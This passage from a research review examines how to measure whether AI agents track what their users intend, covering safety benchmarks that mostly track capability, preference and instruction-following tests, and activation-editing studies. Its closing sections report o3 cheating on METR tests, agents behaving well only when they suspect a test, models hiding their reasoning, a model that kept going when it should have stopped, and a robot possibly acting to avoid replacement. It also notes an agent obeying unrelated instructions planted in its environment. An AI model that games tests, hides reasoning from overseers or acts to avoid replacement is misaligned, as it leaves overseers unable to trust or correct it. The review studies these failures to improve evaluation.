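| Fails at a wrong goal | 6% | 1% |

The agent now completes a job that nobody wanted in 19% of cases, up from 14%. Its score could rise even if its understanding of human intent got worse. If it chose the right goal only 70% of the time after the extra training, it would still succeed in 66.5% of cases.

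In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) measured the choice of goal separately. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the whole state. Here the hidden part is the task the user has in mind.) They took fully specified tasks in shopping, professional work and programming, and had a simulated user start with a vague request. For example, a user who wanted a toy excavator might say "I need something to keep him busy". The model could ask questions and decided when to begin the task. Separately, it ranked 15 candidate tasks by how likely the user was to have intended each one. Random guessing would put the intended task first about 7% of the time.

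When the shopping tasks were fully specified, all 14 models scored between 81% and 88%. With the vaguest requests, they ranked the right product first 22% of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 8% to 54%. The highest score came from a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, while the version with 397 billion scored 24%. Scores on the fully specified tasks barely predicted these differences.

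The models differed more in ability in professional work and programming, and the more capable ones tended to rank the right task higher. Ability explained 43% of the variation in that ranking in professional work and 50% in programming. A component unrelated to ability explained another 39% in each. These shares are rough because they come from 14 models, but they fit the idea that choosing the right task depends partly on something other than the ability to do tasks.

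A small follow-up suggests what that might be. People took the assistant's place for five products, with somewhat clearer requests, and identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. When the models read those people's conversations, their median accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could evidently work out what the user wanted from good answers, but they hadn't gotten such answers themselves. More facts about products wouldn't obviously fix this. However, a language model played the user, and the researchers ran the models with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible, so the models may do better in normal use.

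*No More, No Less* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that use the command line. Its test places useful cues and unrelated instructions in the agent's environment, and the agent should use the cues and ignore the instructions.

| Model | Ordinary tasks solved | Score for task alignment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 72% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51% | 33% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 37% |

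GPT-5.5 used the cues better than any other tested model, but it scored badly because it often carried out the unrelated instructions as well as the task. Developers have since released newer models, but the first two rows show that agents with nearly equal ability can differ greatly in whether they keep to what the user asked.

### Safety scores that follow capability

If success scores can mix an agent's ability with its understanding of what the user wants, safety scores might do the same. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* by comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean passing off gains in capability as gains in safety.

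They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differed most:

capability score = w₁ × (test 1) + w₂ × (test 2) + … + w₁₂ × (test 12)

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. Finally, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the researchers counted anything below 0.4 as low.

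| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
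| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's own view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks closely followed capability. These benchmarks included MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which the researchers chose as common tests of alignment. People prefer answers that are correct and well written, so a model can score higher on either test by knowing more.

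ETHICS and the sycophancy test show the difference between knowledge and behaviour. More capable models were better at recognising what most people consider wrong, as measured by ETHICS, but the sycophancy test found them more inclined to flatter the user. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may generally correlate with capability more strongly than tests of behaviour do, though they want researchers to measure each case instead of relying on the distinction.

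The figure for WMDP is negative because a model that knows more biology also knows more that could help somebody make a weapon. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 couldn't help design a weapon.

The choice of metric can also decide whether a benchmark follows capability. The Brier score, a common measure of how well calibrated a model's confidence is, averages the squared gap between confidence and result, so lower is better. For yes-or-no questions about whether the model's answer is right, it has two parts:

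Brier score = E[(a − c)²] + E[a(1 − a)]

Here c is the model's confidence and a is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 85% confident and right 95% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The second is underconfident but scores 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06, which looks much better. Ren and colleagues found that among chat models, good Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a metric based on the first part alone correlated at 0.20.

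### What a correlation leaves open

A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures only capability. Children with bigger feet know more words, but only because both increase with age. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that summarises *Safetywashing*, suggested a similar explanation for models, since newer ones tend to be more capable and their developers have probably also done more to make them safe. The commenter added that if developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for weapons knowledge could become positive without any change to the test. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show a causal link and depend on the models and capability tests chosen.

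Extra safety work probably doesn't explain all of the correlation, and capability itself probably accounts for much of it. Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to behave as assistants. These models have had little or no training in pleasing or protecting users, yet the correlation was still 0.70 for TruthfulQA and 0.64 for MT-Bench.

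A property may also depend on capability and still be worth having. A cleaning robot is safer if it knows which products give off poisonous gas when mixed, even though scores on a test of this would closely track chemistry scores. Ren and colleagues conclude from such cases that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that will remain as models become more capable. A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since a test that assigned scores at random would have one too.

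### Later tests

Several of the same researchers then designed *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) to measure honesty separately from knowledge. A model first receives a prompt with a reason to lie about a fact, such as a request for a misleading press statement, and then answers neutral questions about the same fact. The test measures accuracy by comparing the neutral answers with the truth, and honesty by comparing them with what the model wrote under pressure. Across 27 models, the amount of computing used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

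The negative figure may make larger models look less honest than they are. A model doesn't count as lying if it dodges the question or has no consistent belief, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs to contradict. But the results don't support the idea that models become more honest as they learn more.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily agents choose harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by ratings from users' votes in Chatbot Arena, but *Safetywashing* had examined the same kind of rating as a measure of alignment.

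In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied agents, comparing a measure of knowledge that combined two exams, MMLU and GPQA, with models' behavior. Knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at simulated customer service. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models, but only −0.16 in an expanded group of 40. Its correlation with resisting jailbreaks was 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41. Models from different developers also differed in safety when their knowledge scores were similar, which suggests that developers' training choices matter, although the study can't establish the cause.

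Wang and colleagues also show how unstable such results can be. Two safety benchmarks seemed to conflict among their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. One of these benchmarks asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents. A program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69 on its main metric, higher than five of the 21 real models.

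The broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of them for the main analysis. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capability were negative. The exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they refuse harmless ones, which measured something distinct. Models that did well on one of these two kinds of test tended to do badly on the other.

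Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as multiple choice, often gave similar rankings even if they were supposed to measure different things, which is another reason for caution about correlations. In one analysis, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

### Has the wording fooled anybody?

Some of the scores that developers publish as evidence of safety largely reflect capability. Desai and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. Yet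 this accuracy score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

*Safetywashing* criticises Google DeepMind for using as a safety metric a part of BBQ that its creators had included only as a comparison. The context in that part gives the answer, so the questions mostly test comprehension, and scores on it had a 0.77 correlation with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* similarly criticises Anthropic for saying in 2023 that its honesty tests checked whether models give accurate and factual information.

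These cases show that developers have put misleading labels on scores, but not that any reader came to trust a model too much or that the developers themselves were confused. *Safetywashing* suggests that public relations and competition for grants encourage the practice, but it doesn't measure how often they do or what readers conclude.

There is even less evidence of confusion in the work on agents. GLAM and TWOSOME define what they mean by alignment, and potential-based shaping was designed so that added knowledge would not change the task's best policy. Their wording and scores could still lead readers to mistake world knowledge for progress on intent. Researchers could find out how often this happens by showing the same result to two groups of people who fund or regulate AI. One group would read that an agent had become better at predicting its environment, and the other that it had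 become better aligned with its environment. Both groups would then say how much they would trust the agent to do what they wanted.

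## What evidence would show that an agent tracks intent?

Researchers can check whether an agent tracks intent by keeping the world the same, changing what the principal wants and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose that 100 owners with identical kitchens ask their robots to put the shopping away. Eighty want the bread in the cupboard and twenty want it in the freezer, and each has told their robot so before. One type of robot always uses the cupboard. Another type tries to follow what its owner said and chooses the right place 75% of the time with each group.

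| Robot | 80 owners who want the cupboard | 20 owners who want the freezer | Average over all owners | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the cupboard | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Uses what the owner said | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The cupboard robot has the higher average over all owners, although it ignores its owners. That average is a poor measure of intent tracking, though it could help a shop that wants as few complaints as possible. The average also depends on which owners are in the sample. With 70 owners who want the cupboard and 30 who want the freezer, the cupboard robot would score 70% and come second.

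Scoring robots on pairs of cases avoids this problem. Each pair has one kitchen and two owners with opposite wishes, and a robot passes only if it acts correctly for both owners. The cupboard robot never passes. The robot that uses what its owner said passes about 56% of pairs (0.75 × 0.75) if its mistakes are independent, and a robot that chooses at random passes 25%.

The test also needs pairs in which the wish stays the same and something irrelevant changes, such as the owner's name. Otherwise, a robot that reacts to every difference could seem to track what people want.

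### The same scene with a different instruction

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a basic version of this test on the action models that control robots in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They first removed the instructions from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks in which the scene often reveals the task. Then they created a new benchmark, LIBERO-CF, with instructions for 50 other tasks that were feasible in LIBERO's scenes.

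| Model | Usual LIBERO tasks | Usual tasks, no instruction | New instruction, did the new task | New instruction, did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

A score of 97% is weak evidence that a model follows instructions, since two of the three models completed more than half the tasks without instructions. The exception is a part of LIBERO in which ten tasks share one scene, where removing the instructions cut all three models' scores to about 10% or less.

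Some of the failures on new tasks came from a lack of skill. Fang and colleagues also recorded whether the gripper touched the right object, a rough sign that the robot was pursuing the right goal. With π0.5, the gripper touched the right object in 30.8% of runs, more than twice the success rate. A success score alone would not have separated the robot's choice of goal from its skill in carrying it out.

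But the models could do more than they had shown. When the researchers removed the old task's object from 15 of the new tasks and kept the instructions the same, average success rose from 20% to 40%.

Their remedy is to exaggerate the effect of the instruction on the robot's movements:

movement = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₁ is the movement predicted from the images and the instruction, a₀ is the movement predicted from the images alone, and an ω above 1 magnifies the difference between them. When a separate model predicted a₀, π0.5 completed 21.7% of the new tasks, up from 13.2%, and did the old task 36.2% of the time, down from 60.9%. This required no demonstrations of the new tasks, so the original model must have had some relevant skills that the instruction was too weak to bring out.

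### Preferences that the usual answer violates

In LIBERO-CF, the instruction states the wish just before the robot acts. But people also mention preferences long before they matter, and an agent that forgets them may fall back on its default. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called PrefEval. A user states or implies a preference, talks about other things and then asks a question to which the usual answer would violate the preference. For example, someone who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. An agent therefore can't do well by giving everyone the usual answer.

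PrefEval has 1,000 preference-question pairs, with each preference expressed in three ways. Across 20 topics, most models followed a clearly stated preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns of unrelated conversation. The table gives results for questions about restaurants. In the runs with a reminder, the prompt included an instruction to consider the user's earlier preference but didn't repeat the preference.

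| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After 300 turns, o1-preview could evidently still find the preference, but it rarely used it without the reminder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed even with the reminder, so they may have been unable to find the preference in such a long conversation. All these models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

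When users revealed a preference indirectly, for instance by turning down some of the options a model offered, models generally followed it less often than when users stated it.

A test like PrefEval can't detect an agent that applies a preference where it doesn't belong. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, criticises preference benchmarks for treating stronger adherence as always better. In its example, an agent gradually comes to treat a user's liking for fast checkout as permission to skip confirmation on a purchase.

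### Reactions instead of statements

The benchmark in *Why Bother Me Again?* can detect some cases where an agent applies a preference too broadly. Its four simulated users show how they want an agent to behave mainly through their reactions, such as correcting it or complaining about a reminder. The researchers based the users on characters from two television comedies and changed their names so that models couldn't just recall the characters' personalities. Each user has 14 kinds of preference, which may differ between work and private life. Over 99 sessions covering four months, five of each user's preferences change.

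The researchers tested four language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with several kinds of memory. Two of their measures count pairs, as in the bread example. For preferences that differ between work and private life, the agent has to get both right. For preferences that change, it has to be right both before and after the change.

| What the agent had | Right preference at the end | Right at work and in private life | Right before and after a change |
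|---|---|---|---|
| No memory of the user | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Three systems that search past sessions | 49.9–50.0% | 19.9–22.2% | 10.8–15.0% |
| A file of notes | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| The correct preference in the prompt | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Choosing at random would give 45.2% in the first column. The file of notes looks modestly helpful on that measure, and it also helped agents keep up with changes. But it made them worse at separating work from private life. In 26.9% of the pairs, an agent with the file applied the preference that was right for one setting to both.

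The last row shows that the models could nearly always identify the right option once told the preference, but didn't always act on it. When an agent had chosen correctly, its behaviour met the researchers' standard in only 60% of cases for five preferences, including brief replies and hidden reasoning, and in 95% of cases for the others. One model chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section giving three reasons for its answer. Tests therefore need to score what an agent does as well as what it says it will do.

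*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a similar test for agents that use tools. Each simulated user sets a series of tasks, and between tasks the agent receives new records that may show a change in the user's preferences.

### Changes of mind

Correcting an agent halfway through a task can reveal whether it settles on a goal at the start and then ignores its principal. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested this with OpenVLA, a 2024 model, on the ten LIBERO tasks that share a scene. They replaced the instruction partway through 285 simulated runs. The robot completed the new task in 35% of runs, some other task in 23 runs, and no task in 163. Success on the new task ranged from 0 out of 24 runs to 24 out of 24, depending on the pair of tasks, and later corrections worked less well. A robot that completed no task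 may have been trying to obey from an awkward position, so those 163 runs don't all show that it ignored the correction.

They also gave OpenVLA prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". It carried out the forbidden task in 79% of runs, about as often as it completed tasks it was told to do (78%). None of the ten instructions in its final round of training contained a negation, so this failure resembles SayCan's trouble with requests for a snack that isn't an apple.

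People often change their minds without saying so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation. For each question, the model chooses among five replies. If the preference has changed, one of the replies suits the old preference.

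All 25 models in the main comparison were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. These differences are small. Accuracy was low even on unchanged preferences, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly. Ten models did worse than random guessing. This was possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the user's history, so default answers tended to be wrong.

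The researchers also gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations relevant to each of 200 questions. The models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. Much of the difficulty therefore came from inferring the change rather than finding the right conversation.

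However, this inference depends partly on typical preferences. This user could become a chief executive and still like Socratic discussion. Later conversations sometimes gave more evidence of the change. When the researchers showed three people the old preference and the conversation about the event, the majority picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions. A model could score well by making the same guess about every new chief executive.

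Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Only 17.5% of the planned events they experienced greatly changed at least two of the six preferences they had expected the event to affect. An agent that assumed a large change in preferences after every event would usually be wrong, so a good test also includes events that don't change preferences.

### Unfamiliar places and missing facts

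An agent may have learned a goal that matches its principal's wishes only in familiar surroundings. Testing it in an unfamiliar environment can reveal the mismatch. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, find its way to a goal square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal.

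Then the researchers removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The agent still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its unnecessary moves were towards the key. It made few unnecessary moves, so the 75% is less striking than it sounds. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up that key in 67% of runs.

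Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that an agent that knows what keys are for has no reason to collect spare keys. This agent was still drawn to the key, even though its prompt explained what the key did. The success rate in the maze without a door barely reflected this attraction.

Before concluding that an agent disregarded a wish, researchers also have to check what it knew. A robot that leaves the bread on the counter may not have discovered the freezer. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check that could help. Agents completed tasks in simulated buildings described in text, then answered questions about where things were, how rooms connected and which key opened which lock. If an agent had never had the chance to learn something, the correct response was to say that it couldn't answer.

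GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed 34% of the tasks but answered 59% correctly. Part of Qwen's advantage on the questions may come from the scoring, because "can't answer" is the correct response to more questions when an agent has seen less of a building. Still, the results suggest that an agent's task success rate is not a reliable measure of what it knows.

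A similar check should test whether the agent recognises what the user wants. The definition of misalignment that OpenAI's researchers used for Codex requires such a check, and Han and colleagues ran one when they tested whether robot models recognised which action served a requested value.

### Finding a goal inside the model

Researchers can also look for a model's internal representation of the goal, change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This could provide stronger evidence than behaviour alone, because it tests whether the representation affects what the model does. Few studies have done this so far.

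The most direct example is Srivastava and Aqlan's study of OpenVLA, a model that processes text and images in 32 layers. In each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations. The researchers ran the model on the same image with two different instructions, copied activations from one run into the other, and measured how far the first part of the robot's movement shifted towards the task whose activations they had copied.

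Copying the activations of the words that differed moved it 94% of the way at layer 8, but only 18% from layer 16 onwards. By layer 16, the last token of the prompt held most of the information that determined the first part of the movement.

To redirect the robot, the researchers then added fixed values, calculated from other runs, to the activations of the instruction at layer 8. The robot carried out the other task in 12 of 18 runs. Edits at layers 12 to 20 failed in all 158 runs when they used fixed values or were made only once before the model began choosing a movement. Some of these edits changed the first part of the movement, but the model could still use the original instruction for the rest. When the researchers instead replaced the activations for every part of the movement at layer 24, the robot switched tasks in 15 of 18 runs.

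This is good evidence that the researchers found something that controls which task the robot does, although it comes from one model in one simulated scene. The thing they found seems to represent the task named in the instruction, which isn't always what the person wants. A program they trained to read the goal from the model's activations gave similar results for "do this" and "do not do this".

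In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what three small language models believe about their users, such as a user's education or reasons for asking. They compressed a model's activations after a conversation into 128 numbers and added these to a second copy of the model that hadn't been given the conversation. They trained the compression so that the second copy would answer questions about the user as the first did.

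Changing these numbers changes the belief. In Llama 3.1 8B, doing so switched 78% of answers about the chosen trait to a different value, compared with 21% when the researchers edited the original activations and 13% with a random edit. The method wasn't very precise, since it also changed 37% of answers about other traits. Changing the belief sometimes changed behaviour too. A model edited to believe its user had a low income recommended cheaper travel, and changing its belief about the user's intent could change whether it refused a request.

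In the grid experiment, Arghal and colleagues could read roughly where the agent located itself and the goal, and its moves were broadly consistent with those positions. Such readings could help distinguish an agent that is mistaken about the goal's location from one that is heading for something else. However, the researchers didn't edit the positions, so they didn't test whether the agent's behaviour depended on them.

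None of these experiments involved an agent that inferred a person's unstated wish and acted on it over a long task. A closer test would be to find where a household robot represents the belief that its owner wants the bread in the freezer, change only that belief so that the owner wants it in the cupboard, and see whether the robot puts it there.

### What passing would leave open

An agent can pass many of these tests by following the wording of its instructions. To rule this out, researchers can vary the wording and the intent separately. If two owners show a robot different habits and then both say "put the bread away", the robot should respond differently to each. If one owner phrases the same request in two ways, the robot should do the same thing both times. *Why Bother Me Again?* and *HorizonBench* don't rely on stated wishes alone, but their simulated users' preferences come from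 lists that the researchers or their software wrote. An agent that does well on them could still fail with a real person whose wish isn't on the list.

The agent may also behave well only when it suspects a test. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with a different goal could do what people want while that was useful to it. More tests of the same kind wouldn't necessarily reveal this. If an agent treats tests like any other task and disregards its principal once in a hundred tasks, it has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests (0.99³⁰⁰). But an agent that can recognise tests might pass all 300 and disregard its principal afterwards.

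Reading the agent's reasoning would help only if the reasoning were complete and honest. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

Passing these tests also would not show that the agent would keep the same motive under pressure. In most of them, the agent gives up little by doing what its principal wants. The robot, for example, can put the bread in the cupboard as easily as in the freezer. By contrast, o3 cheated in METR's tests when an honest attempt might have earned a lower score, and Claude Mythos 5 kept going when stopping would have meant leaving its exercise unsolved.

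Researchers could test this by giving the robot increasingly strong reasons to ignore the wish, such as a growing reward for each item it puts in the cupboard. If the robot still used the freezer, they would know that its motive outweighed rewards of that size, but not what the motive was. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even a complete record of a person's behaviour fits many different goals. Similarly, the robot might be trying to please its owner or only to avoid being replaced.
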